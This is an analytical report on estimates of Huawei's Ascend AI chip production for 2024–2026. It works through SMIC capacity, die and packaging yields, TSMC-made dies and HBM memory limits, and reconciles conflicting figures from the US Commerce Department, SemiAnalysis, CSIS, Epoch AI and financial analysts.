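# How many Ascend AI chips Huawei makes: estimates from SMIC capacity, yields, TSMC-made dies and memory supply

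## What an Ascend chip is made of and how its output is counted

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI processors. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, and Chinese firms now buy its successors to train and run AI models, largely because US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. The number of Ascend chips Huawei can make in a year therefore affects how much computing power China has and how well the controls work.

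Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Outsiders estimate the number from what goes into the chips, and their estimates differ widely. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 or fewer in 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast about 800,000, and the research institute Epoch AI has since arrived at the same figure. Most of the disagreement is about factories and memory supplies, but some published figures also differ because they count different objects. A reader needs to know how an Ascend chip is assembled to tell what each figure counts.

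### From wafer to package

An Ascend begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, prints the same circuit repeatedly across the wafer in a grid. Machines then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. The die that does an Ascend's computing is its logic die. Random manufacturing flaws ruin many logic dies, and the usable share is called the die yield.

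A die counts as "good" if it works well enough for Huawei to package and sell it, even if it has flaws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Huawei lists versions of the Ascend 910B with 20 to 25 active cores (the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic), compared with 30 to 32 in the 2019 chip. CSET thinks one likely reason is that flaws kept Huawei from activating the other cores.

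A logic die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks, each made of several memory dies piled on top of one another. The HBM stacks sit next to the logic die on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with copper wiring, which provides the thousands of very short connections needed to move data fast enough between memory and logic. Packaging joins the logic dies, stacks and interposer into one device, which is the chip, or unit, that Huawei sells. Some devices fail at this stage even though every part worked beforehand, and the share that survives is the packaging yield.

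Huawei designs the Ascend through its subsidiary HiSilicon. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes logic dies for it on a 7nm-class process. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading foundry, made the dies for the original 910 and later made more for Huawei through intermediaries, without Huawei's name on the order. The HBM has come mainly from Samsung in South Korea, and two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC, are only now increasing production. China has long been strong in packaging, and Epoch AI lists JCET, Tongfu and Huatian among the firms with decades of experience in it.

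So an Ascend chip may contain very little silicon made in China. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of the Ascend 910C and found logic dies from TSMC and older-generation HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. An estimate based only on SMIC's wafers will miss every chip built on a TSMC die.

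### The 910B and the 910C

Two models account for nearly all the output in dispute for 2024 and 2025. The 910B has one logic die of about 665 mm², a size that the market research firm TrendForce also reports, and four HBM stacks. Each stack holds 16 GB, which gives the chip 64 GB of memory. (One variant, the 910B4, appears to make do with two stacks and 32 GB, according to CSET.)

The 910C is roughly two 910Bs in one package. It has two identical compute dies that share eight memory stacks, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper by Huawei's engineers on the company's 384-chip computing system. Each stack holds 16 GB, for a total of 128 GB.

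Ascend chip names are easy to confuse. The Huawei paper calls the 910C the "Ascend 910". CSET notes that the 2019 generation included a "910 B", with a space, which is a different chip from the 910B that first appeared in Huawei's documents in 2022.

A 910C uses the same dies and memory as two 910Bs, so a factory that switches from the 910B to the 910C makes half as many chips from the same materials. This makes unit counts from different years hard to compare. Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 are 910Cs. That is a 59% rise in units, but the number of logic dies in them rises by more than 90% if the remaining 2025 chips are 910Bs.

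### The output formula

Every estimate built up from inputs rests on some version of the same calculation. A 910C needs two good dies and eight stacks, and whichever runs out first sets the number that Huawei can assemble. Packaging losses then come off the result:

> **chips per year** = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

> **good dies** = wafers × allocation × dies per wafer × die yield + dies drawn from stock

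"Wafers" means the advanced wafers that SMIC processes in the year, or twelve times its monthly average. Allocation is the share of those wafers that goes to Ascend dies rather than to phone processors or other customers' chips, which use the same production lines. TSMC made most of the dies drawn from stock. The HBM stacks may also come from both a stockpile and new supply.

This example uses invented round numbers. Suppose SMIC uses 1,000 wafers for Ascend dies, Huawei has no dies in stock, and all the output goes into 910Cs. Each wafer holds 80 dies, about as many as fit at this die size, and 40% of them are good. Packaging yield is 75%.

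| Step | Ample memory | Only 80,000 HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on 1,000 wafers | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Good dies at 40% yield | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Pairs of good dies | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Sets of eight stacks | 16,000 or more | 10,000 |
| Chips assembled | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips that work, at 75% | 12,000 | 7,500 |

In the right-hand column, 12,000 good dies are left over. Huawei can keep them for another year, but they don't add to this year's count.

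If SMIC's yield rises to 60%, output with ample memory grows from 12,000 chips to 18,000. With only 80,000 memory stacks, output stays at 7,500, even if SMIC also doubles its wafers. Packaging yield affects output in both cases because it applies to every chip assembled. Raising it from 75% to 90% increases output from 12,000 to 14,400 with ample memory, and from 7,500 to 9,000 with 80,000 stacks. SMIC's yield therefore affects Ascend output only in a year when logic dies are the scarce part. One of the main disagreements among the estimates is whether logic dies were scarce in 2025.

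Apart from the 910B4, the 910B and 910C use four memory stacks per logic die. Whatever the mix of models, memory is therefore the scarce part if there are fewer than four stacks for each good die, and logic dies are scarce if there are more. The 32,000 good dies in the example would need 128,000 stacks.

The formula counts all the dies and memory in a failed package as lost. At a 75% packaging yield, each working 910C therefore uses about 2.7 good dies and 10.7 memory stacks on average. The 75% estimate comes from industry sources who spoke to the Washington think tank CSIS for *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Epoch AI assumes 80%.

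The same calculation applies for 2026, but some of its inputs change. The Ascend 950, the 910C's successor, has two logic dies, which Epoch AI estimates at about 400 mm² each. They are smaller than the 910C's, so more of them fit on a wafer. One version uses four HBM stacks. The other probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, in which case its output would not depend on HBM.

### Dies, capacity and shipments

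Three mix-ups recur in the debate over these numbers, and the simplest is between dies and chips. In everyday use, Epoch AI notes, "chip" can mean either the bare piece of silicon or the complete device. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B logic dies for Huawei. Each 910C uses two, so CSIS correctly counted them as enough for 1 million 910Cs. Tom's Hardware then ran the headline *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. A reader who takes those chips for 910Cs gets double the true number, even before packaging losses. After losses of a quarter, 2 million dies yield 750,000 working 910Cs, and the headline figure is 2.7 times that number.

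The headline could be nearly right only if Huawei put every die into a single-die 910B, or if the 910C also had just one logic die. Huawei's paper shows that the 910C has two, describing one group of processors in its system as "16 Ascend 910 NPUs (32 dies)", where NPU is Huawei's term for the finished chip. Tom's Hardware had argued, against CSIS, that the 910C has one. Nvidia's counts can cause the same confusion. It announced a system in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages.

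It is just as easy to confuse capacity, which is what a factory could make under stated assumptions, with output, which is what it actually makes. CSIS calculated that if SMIC reached 50,000 7nm wafers a month and used all of them for Ascends, it would make 4 million dies a month. At a 20% yield, 800,000 of those would be good, enough for 400,000 910Cs. In the formula, this means an allocation of 100%, no packaging losses and as much memory as Huawei wants. CSIS presented this as a hypothetical and thought it unlikely, because Huawei needs the same wafers for phones, laptops and network equipment, and SMIC has other customers. Quoted without those conditions, 400,000 a month looks like a forecast of nearly 5 million chips a year.

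A forecast of finished chips can also be mistaken for foundry capacity. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but forecast only 805,000 finished Ascends because there was not enough HBM for the rest. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* summarised this as a foundry capacity of 805,000 units a year that the HBM shortage keeps Huawei from reaching. The 805,000 figure already reflects the shortage, so anyone who reduces it further for scarce memory will count the shortage twice.

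A chip counts as produced once it has been successfully packaged, and as shipped once it leaves for a customer, which may be in a later quarter or year. A count of sales to outside buyers would omit the chips Huawei installs in its own data centres. The main estimates seldom distinguish production from shipments. Patel and colleagues give their "production" as units shipped, and Epoch AI uses the same figure of 800,000 for Huawei's production in 2025 and for its shipments.

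The delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip can greatly change a year's count. Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished Ascend that contains the memory. Suppose a new production line has the same delay and, from January, starts enough wafers each month for 12,000 chips. Counting by wafers started gives 144,000 chips for the year, while counting finished chips gives 84,000, because only the wafers started from January to July have become chips by the end of December. The delay matters more when production is growing faster. In Epoch AI's model for 2026, the five-month lag and the choice to treat memory capacity forecasts as year-end levels together cut the number of Ascends built with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

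Running totals are also easy to confuse with annual figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to add up all the AI chips available to China, estimates that the country has acquired roughly 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. That total of about 1.25 million is consistent with an estimate of 800,000 for 2025, because both come from Epoch AI's data and the total includes chips from the start of 2024.

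### The export controls behind the numbers

Many of the inputs above changed when the US government cut off a supply. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, barred foreign foundries from making Huawei's chips, and TSMC stopped producing the Ascend 910 that September. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. In mid-2023 the Netherlands added its own controls on lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. In October 2023 BIS extended its chip limits to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted to stay within the 2022 rules. BIS announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. On 15 January 2025 the Commerce Department announced the foundry rule, which set up a list of approved chip designers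 to stop Chinese AI firms from reaching TSMC through shell companies.

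## Low estimates for 2025: the Commerce Department's 200,000 and reports of 300,000 to 400,000

The lowest estimate for 2025 comes from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave an early version of it to a Senate subcommittee on 4 June 2025. When Senator Chris Coons cited a Financial Times report that China was making fewer than 400,000 advanced chips, Lutnick replied that the number was "probably closer to 200,000" (Rev transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*).

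It is unclear what Lutnick was counting. Less than a minute earlier, he had given 200,000 as the number of wafers made in the United States and then mixed up wafers and chips. Zuhair's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says China Is Far Behind* quotes a Bloomberg account in which the 200,000 covers chips that train AI or run smartphones. The figure can't include smartphone chips, because Huawei alone makes more than 50 million of them a year, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official who spoke to ChinaTalk for *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

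### Kessler's testimony

Eight days later, at a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on 12 June, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, about Lutnick's 200,000. Huizenga wanted to know whether it was the government's formal estimate, and whether it meant Huawei's AI chips or all Chinese ones, Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" and that Commerce expected "most or all" of that to go to companies in China, according to Reuters in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). He added that the figure should not give Americans a "false sense of security", because China was spending huge amounts to make more and better AI chips and was "catching up quickly".

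Kessler's figure was an upper limit, and it was for capacity, so an actual output of 100,000 Ascends would also have been consistent with it. Later accounts often dropped both qualifications. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000". Six months later McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), wrote that Commerce had asserted that China would make 200,000 AI chips, which turns a limit on Huawei's capacity into a forecast of China's output.

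Commerce does not appear to have published a later figure. Kessler returned to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026, but his written testimony, Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, covers penalties, staffing, tariffs and connected cars, and gives no number for Ascends. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, described the hearing in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). The chip disclosures it reports concern China's purchases of Nvidia's H200, which the US government had cleared for sale there in December 2025. Kessler called the quantity small but gave no figure.

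The closest thing to a newer official estimate is second-hand and covers 2026. A December letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that the White House, in deciding to allow H200 sales, considered estimates that 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026. If that figure and the Commerce Department's 200,000 for 2025 count the same thing, Huawei's capacity would have to grow at least tenfold in a year.

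### What 200,000 chips would require

Commerce has not published how it reached its figure, but the output formula can be used to work out what inputs would produce it. Suppose all 200,000 chips are 910Cs and 75% of assembled chips work. Huawei would then have to assemble about 267,000, which takes 533,000 good dies and 2.1 million HBM stacks. At a die yield of 20%, a wafer with room for 80 dies gives 16 good ones, so SMIC would need to process about 33,000 wafers for Ascends over the year, or 2,800 a month.

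That is not many compared with SMIC's capacity for 7nm-class and better chips, which Patel and colleagues put at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, an estimate they call conservative. The table shows how the requirement changes with other yields. Its lowest yields, 10% for dies and 50% for packaging, are ones that McGuire described to ChinaTalk as low but possible.

| Die yield | Packaging yield | Good dies needed for 200,000 910Cs | Wafers a month | Share of 45,000 |
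|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 533,000 | 1,400 | 3% |
| 20% | 75% | 533,000 | 2,800 | 6% |
| 10% | 50% | 800,000 | 8,300 | 19% |

At the more usual yields, SMIC would make fewer than 200,000 910Cs only if it gave Ascends a very small part of its advanced capacity. The lower yields in the bottom row make the Commerce figure easier to understand. McGuire paired those yields with an allocation of 25%, at which SMIC would reach 200,000 910Cs with an average of about 33,000 advanced wafers a month. That average is plausible for a year in which capacity was still growing towards 45,000. Commerce may have calculated its figure another way, but low yields and a plausible capacity are enough to produce it.

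McGuire's more generous assumptions were a 30% die yield, 75% packaging yield and 50% allocation. At 45,000 wafers a month for a full year, they give 2.4 million 910Cs, while the harsh assumptions give 270,000. An estimate of Ascend production could therefore be wrong by a factor of nine even if SMIC's wafer capacity were known exactly.

### What Commerce may have counted

The wafer calculation leaves out the dies that TSMC had already made. CSIS's sources put these at more than 2 million, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 200,000 chips. Huawei used some of the dies in 2024. If all 507,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for that year were 910Bs with TSMC dies, and a quarter of the assembled chips failed, Huawei used about 700,000 dies that year. At two dies per chip and the same failure rate, the remaining 1.3 million would be enough for nearly 500,000 910Cs in 2025, without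 any dies from SMIC.

A memory shortage doesn't obviously explain the low figure either. Making 200,000 910Cs takes 2.1 million memory stacks, about a sixth of the 13 million that Patel and colleagues think China had obtained.

Commerce has not explained Kessler's wording, so any reading of it is inference, but the one that best fits the stockpile is that Commerce counted only chips with SMIC-made dies. "Production capacity" is a natural phrase for what Chinese factories can make, which is also what controls on chipmaking equipment are supposed to limit. On this reading, the stockpile comes on top of the 200,000, and Huawei could have shipped several times as many chips without contradicting Commerce's figure. However, Kessler spoke of Huawei's Ascend capacity without excluding foreign dies, and a member of Congress who wanted to know how many chips China would get would have taken the number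 as a total.

Commerce's estimate may instead cover only the 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, and exclude the 910B. That would account for part of the stockpile, because Huawei could have put the remaining dies into 910Bs. But Kessler said "Ascend" without naming a model, and this reading doesn't explain why Huawei would make so few of its best chip when it had so many dies.

The difference between capacity and shipments explains less of the gap than it seems to. A factory can't make more than its capacity, so if Commerce's limit covered chips from every source, Huawei could have shipped more than 200,000 in 2025 only by selling chips it had finished earlier. A stock of bare dies would not get around the limit, because Huawei would still have to package them, and packaging is part of production.

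The remaining possibility is that Commerce meant a total and set it too low. Patel and colleagues, who forecast 805,000, call the reported 200,000 "significantly off the mark". But McGuire, who had worked on the same questions inside the government until earlier that year, told ChinaTalk that if the government put out a number there was "probably good reason for that". That experience gives the remark some weight, but the remark doesn't show what the number covers. The testimony is consistent with the stockpile only if the 200,000 counts just SMIC's production.

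### Press reports of 300,000 to 400,000

The figure of 400,000 that Coons put to Lutnick probably comes from a Financial Times report from early 2025. According to TechPowerUp's summary of the report, Huawei planned to make roughly 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs that year. That is twice Kessler's limit of 200,000 chips, but the 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two, so the planned chips would contain about 500,000 dies. If Commerce meant 910Cs, its 200,000 chips would contain 400,000 dies, and Huawei's plan would need only a quarter more silicon.

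On 30 September 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei to Double Output of AI Chip as Nvidia Wavers in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, "roughly double this year's level". Halving that rounded target gives about 300,000 for 2025. The same people said that US sanctions had made it hard for Huawei to ship the chips for much of 2025.

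McGuire told ChinaTalk that the 300,000 figure "validates Commerce's numbers of 200,000" because it is in the same range. But 300,000 is 50% above Commerce's figure, which was an upper limit, and it counts only 910Cs. Bloomberg also reported that output of the whole Ascend line would reach as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to the version of its report in The Japan Times. SemiWiki gives the corresponding figure for 2025 as about 1 million and says the estimates include inventory and allow for manufacturing yields.

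The 300,000 910Cs contain 600,000 dies, which leaves 400,000 of the million. If Huawei sold the rest as single-die 910Bs, it made about 700,000 Ascends. The total is lower if the million includes dies later lost in packaging. At a 75% packaging yield, 300,000 working 910Cs require 800,000 dies, and the remaining 200,000 make 150,000 910Bs, for a total of 450,000. Either way, Bloomberg's sources implied a total more than twice Kessler's limit, so their report is a low estimate only if the 910C is treated as the whole Ascend line.

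The upper end of that range matches a forecast that was already public. According to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), Mizuho Securities analyst Vijay Rakesh expected in May 2025 that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascends of all models that year. So the press reports don't clearly support the Commerce Department's estimate, though people often cite them as if they did.

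### McGuire's 400,000 and 800,000

McGuire's CFR study, which followed in December 2025, is the most detailed case for a low figure. It compares Huawei's total computing power with Nvidia's, and assumes a figure for Huawei's output. The median case assumes that Huawei makes 400,000 910Cs in 2025, which McGuire describes as the high end of public estimates, and puts Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's computing power for the year. A second case doubles output to 800,000, which raises the share to only about 5%. McGuire did not think 800,000 likely, but included it to show that Huawei would fall far short even with very favourable assumptions.

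Neither number is derived from wafers, yields or memory, so the study isn't independent evidence that Huawei made 400,000 chips. Both cases also consist entirely of 910Cs, which have two logic dies each, so the 800,000 chips in the high case contain 1.6 million dies. Patel and colleagues' forecast of 805,000 chips includes some 910Bs and needs fewer than 1.5 million dies. McGuire treats the high case as an extreme assumption, but it requires only slightly more dies than this ordinary forecast from another firm.

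McGuire's study calls 800,000 "double the highest public estimates". That was wrong when McGuire wrote it, because Mizuho's estimate of 700,000 had been public since May and SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 since September.

Part of the explanation may be a mistake about SemiAnalysis. According to the CFR study, SemiAnalysis put Huawei's potential for 2025 at up to 1.5 million dies, but expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because HBM was short. The firm's September report, by Patel and colleagues, gives different numbers for that year:

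| | CFR's account of SemiAnalysis | SemiAnalysis's September 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Finished Ascends, 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | 805,000 |
| Finished Ascends, 2026 | not given | 250,000–300,000 |
| What SMIC's dies would allow in 2025 | up to 1.5 million dies | 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs |

The most likely explanation is that the study moved the 2026 forecast into 2025. It gives a memory shortage as the reason, as Patel and colleagues do for 2026, when they expected Huawei to depend on about 2 million Chinese-made stacks. The study also seems to have mistaken a total of 1.5 million finished chips for a number of dies. A million 910Cs and half a million 910Bs would take 2.5 million dies. McGuire could have been relying on another SemiAnalysis publication, and the lower bound of 200,000 doesn't appear in the September report, but the study and the report overlap closely.

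Correcting the error barely changes McGuire's main conclusion, because the high case already covers an output of about 800,000, but it removes one of the estimates supporting the median. Without SemiAnalysis, the remaining low estimates are Commerce's unexplained limit and press reports about Huawei's plans, one of which implies a larger total than its headline number.

### The case that SMIC made few of the dies

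McGuire suggests that TSMC, rather than SMIC, may have made the vast majority of the dies in 910Bs and 910Cs, or even all of them. If so, the 2025 count reflects a stockpile of dies that Huawei was using up, and it shouldn't be used to project future Chinese production.

TSMC-made dies alone could have covered McGuire's estimate. The 400,000 910Cs take about 1.1 million dies at a 75% packaging yield. With the roughly 700,000 dies for 2024, the two years need 1.8 million, which is less than the smaller estimate of the TSMC stockpile. Even SemiAnalysis's much higher count for 2025 brings the two-year total to only about 2.6 million dies, and Patel and colleagues believe TSMC made more than 2.9 million. By their numbers, Huawei could have built every Ascend of 2024 and 2025 without SMIC. It would have needed SMIC's dies to reach 800,000 chips in 2025 only if the stockpile was closer to 2 million.

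McGuire's main evidence is Huawei's product roadmap, published in September 2025. Both versions of the Ascend 950 planned for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C, and companies rarely replace their best chip with a slower one. The change would make sense if the 910C depended on dies that only TSMC could supply in quantity, and Huawei had designed the 950 around what SMIC could make. The teardowns, which found TSMC dies in several 910Cs, support this explanation. McGuire writes only that the roadmap "could indicate" this, and in the appendix calls the number of 910Bs and 910Cs made wholly in China unknown.

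John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, went further in the committee's December letter. He wrote that the available evidence suggested the 910C was not made in China, and that it was far from clear that China could make it "at scale, or even at all".

A slower chip could have other explanations. McGuire suggested to ChinaTalk that Huawei might be moving from two dies to one. Epoch AI describes the 950 as having two smaller dies, with about 800 mm² of logic silicon in total, compared with 1,330 mm² in the 910C. A foundry that can make large dies but ruins most of them has good reason to switch to smaller ones. The roadmap is therefore evidence that SMIC found the 910C's die difficult to make, and it fits low yields at least as well as it fits no production.

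A TSMC die in a 910C does not show that SMIC was idle, either. Huawei would naturally use the dies it had already paid for, and could put SMIC's into 910Bs or keep them for later. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC was already making Ascend dies with a small share of its wafers, and the Financial Times, in the report behind the 400,000 figure, said that yields on the Ascend line had doubled to 40% within a year. Moolenaar's own letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. That would be strange if SMIC could make nothing useful for Huawei, though some of those orders would have been for phone processors.

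It therefore seems unlikely that SMIC made none. The weaker claim, that SMIC made few, is harder to dismiss, because the 2025 totals don't require it to have made many. This claim also fits the reading of Kessler's testimony in which "at or below 200,000" counts only chips made by SMIC, and so would describe how little of Huawei's output was Chinese.

### How both sides use a low number

Supporters of export controls see low output as proof that the controls work. McGuire draws this conclusion and argues that Huawei is no reason to loosen them. A low number also makes American sales look more consequential, because if Huawei can't make enough chips to replace the Nvidia H20s that Chinese firms are refused, each H20 sold adds to China's computing power and doesn't merely take a sale from Huawei. After Nvidia announced in July 2025 that it would apply to resume selling the H20 in China, Moolenaar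 cited Kessler's estimate in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) and noted that a single xAI data centre already held more than 200,000 processors.

People who want to sell more American chips abroad can also cite the 200,000 estimate. If Huawei can't meet demand at home, it has few chips to offer elsewhere, and American firms have time to win customers before Huawei's output grows. When Representative Ami Bera called 200,000 "a surprisingly small number" and asked how China was closing the gap, Kessler replied, according to Zafar, that the United States was trying both to keep American technology from Huawei and to get American AI chips used around the world, through deals like those it had just made in the Middle East.

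But a low number weakens the most common argument for such sales, that Huawei will supply whoever the United States turns away. Right after he and Lutnick had settled on 200,000, Coons told him he didn't accept that China would provide the chips if the United States refused them to the United Arab Emirates. If output is that low, supporters of sales have to argue from how fast Huawei will grow, and the White House reportedly had "a few million" 910Cs in mind when it approved the H200. McGuire told ChinaTalk that American companies gained a reason to exaggerate Huawei's output once Washington began to allow sales of chips slightly better than China's best. Supporters of controls have a reason to understate it, so the 200,000 estimate suits them.

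## High estimates for 2025: about 800,000 chips

Many of the higher figures for 2025 trace back to SemiAnalysis. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues there forecast 805,000 Ascend chips for the year, a figure that was partly a prediction because nearly four months remained. It includes chips with dies made by either SMIC or TSMC, so it is broader than the Commerce Department's 200,000 if Commerce counted only SMIC-made dies.

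### How SemiAnalysis reaches 805,000

Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made dies at more than 2.9 million. These dies fit both the 910B and the 910C, and Huawei used them through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC struggled to get its own production going. They write that Ascend output would have been much lower without the stockpile, which they expected to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026.

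According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC began increasing its output of Ascend dies in the third quarter of 2024, made hundreds of thousands in the first half of 2025, and could make as many as 1.2 million in the fourth quarter. Patel and colleagues expected logic dies to stop limiting Ascend production by the end of 2025.

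Memory supply limits production instead. The estimate of 805,000 chips already accounts for the HBM shortage, and any smuggled memory would raise the total. For 2024, Patel and colleagues estimate 507,000 chips, most of them 910Bs.

They reject the reported 200,000 outright, but the argument they give just before that is about 2026, and Kessler was talking about 2025. They say SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity "as soon as early next year". They reply to Kessler better with their forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. If that is right, Commerce's figure was far too low even if it counted only chips with SMIC dies.

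### What the dies alone would allow

Elsewhere in the same report, Patel and colleagues write that Huawei would make 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 if it had enough memory for all its logic dies. That is about 300,000 fewer than their other ceiling of 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

Packaging losses probably explain the difference. If Huawei has enough dies to assemble 1 million 910Cs and 469,000 910Bs, and 80% of the assembled chips work, it gets about 1,175,000 working chips. "Almost half a million" fairly describes 469,000, and 80% is the packaging yield that Epoch AI uses. This is a reconstruction, since Patel and colleagues say only that they assume lower packaging yields than those of foreign firms such as ASE and Amkor, but the numbers fit closely.

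It is less clear who made these dies. Patel and colleagues attribute the larger figure to SMIC alone, while the 1,175,000 is supposed to use "all leading edge logic die capacity". That should include the remaining TSMC dies, so the 1,175,000 should be higher than a ceiling for SMIC alone, but the two match. Either the 1,175,000 leaves out the TSMC dies, or "SMIC's production" loosely refers to dies from both foundries.

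The larger ceiling requires nearly 2.5 million dies, and whether SMIC makes all of them affects the dispute with Commerce. If Huawei used about 700,000 TSMC dies in 2024, it had 2.2 million left, and SMIC would have to add fewer than 300,000. Those would make only about 110,000 working 910Cs, well within Kessler's limit. 3DTested reports 1.2 million SMIC dies for the last quarter, which supports the literal reading that SMIC makes all 2.5 million. But as long as the question is open, SemiAnalysis's rejection of the Commerce figure is weaker than it looks.

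Patel and colleagues also write that they expect Huawei to be able to make "millions of chips this year". That is above both ceilings, unless "chips" here means dies.

### What the TSMC stockpile could yield

In March 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS gave figures that imply a similar total from the stockpile alone. Its 2 million TSMC dies would make 750,000 working 910Cs after packaging losses.

The CSIS figure of 750,000 is the number of 910Cs that Huawei could make from one stock of dies, over however many years it took to use them. It is not a forecast of output in 2025. Huawei had probably put some of the dies into 910Bs in 2024, and SMIC was also making new dies, which the calculation leaves out. Output in 2025 could therefore have been well below or well above 750,000 without contradicting CSIS. Allen's own expectation, that China would have millions of Ascends "within the next year or two",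 covered a longer period.

The calculation also assumes that Huawei had enough memory for the dies. Allen thought this likely because industry sources said Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of planned production.

A month later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) published the same kind of ceiling in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, based on a larger stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025. Those chips would use all 2.9 million dies, so the calculation allows for no packaging losses. At an 80% packaging yield, the total would fall from 1.85 million chips to 1.48 million. SemiAnalysis's September figures for the two years add up to 1.31 million, which is still below that.

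A teardown of the 910C, which Notebookcheck also reported, found TSMC dies inside. This contradicts Tom's Hardware, which objected to CSIS's calculation by arguing that the 910C "has nothing to do with TSMC". If that were true, Huawei could not have made any 910Cs from the stockpile.

### Mizuho and Bernstein

Two estimates from financial analysts are slightly lower. One is from a May 2025 Mizuho note, quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units of Its Ascend 910*, which puts the 910A, 910B and 910C together "potentially at 700k+ units". TechNode reported this as an expected 700,000 shipments, omitting "potentially" and the plus sign. The quoted sentence doesn't divide the total among the models, so 700,000 chips could contain anywhere from 700,000 to 1.4 million logic dies.

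The investment research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute compiles its data on AI chip sales. Epoch AI's own figures for 2025 are about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs.

### The same estimates in dies

Counting dies instead of chips changes which estimates agree. The last column of the table counts the logic dies inside working chips and excludes those lost in packaging, though Bloomberg's figure may include some lost dies.

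| Estimate | Period | 910Bs | 910Cs | All chips | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | about 450,000 | about 50,000 | 507,000 | about 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 400,000 | 50,000 | 450,000 | 500,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 million |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
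| Mizuho | 2025 | not given | not given | 700,000 or more | 0.7 million or more |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2025 | not given | 300,000 | not given | up to 1 million |
| Stockpile calculation from CSIS | no single year | none | 750,000 | 750,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates for 2024 are close together, apart from a Financial Times figure of 200,000 910Bs that Epoch AI treats as an outlier. For 2025, SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 chips is 15% higher than Bernstein's 700,000, but almost 40% higher when counted in dies. Bernstein's die count is within 5% of the one from the Bloomberg report that people usually cite as a low estimate.

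Most of the gap comes from the 910C. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 of them, more than twice as many as Bloomberg's sources. According to Bloomberg's report, as published in Gulf News, Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, with about 100,000 more reserved for its own cloud unit and possibly some state-linked projects. If SemiAnalysis is right, either Huawei made about 350,000 more 910Cs than those plans called for, or Bloomberg's sources knew about only part of the production.

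### How independent the estimates are

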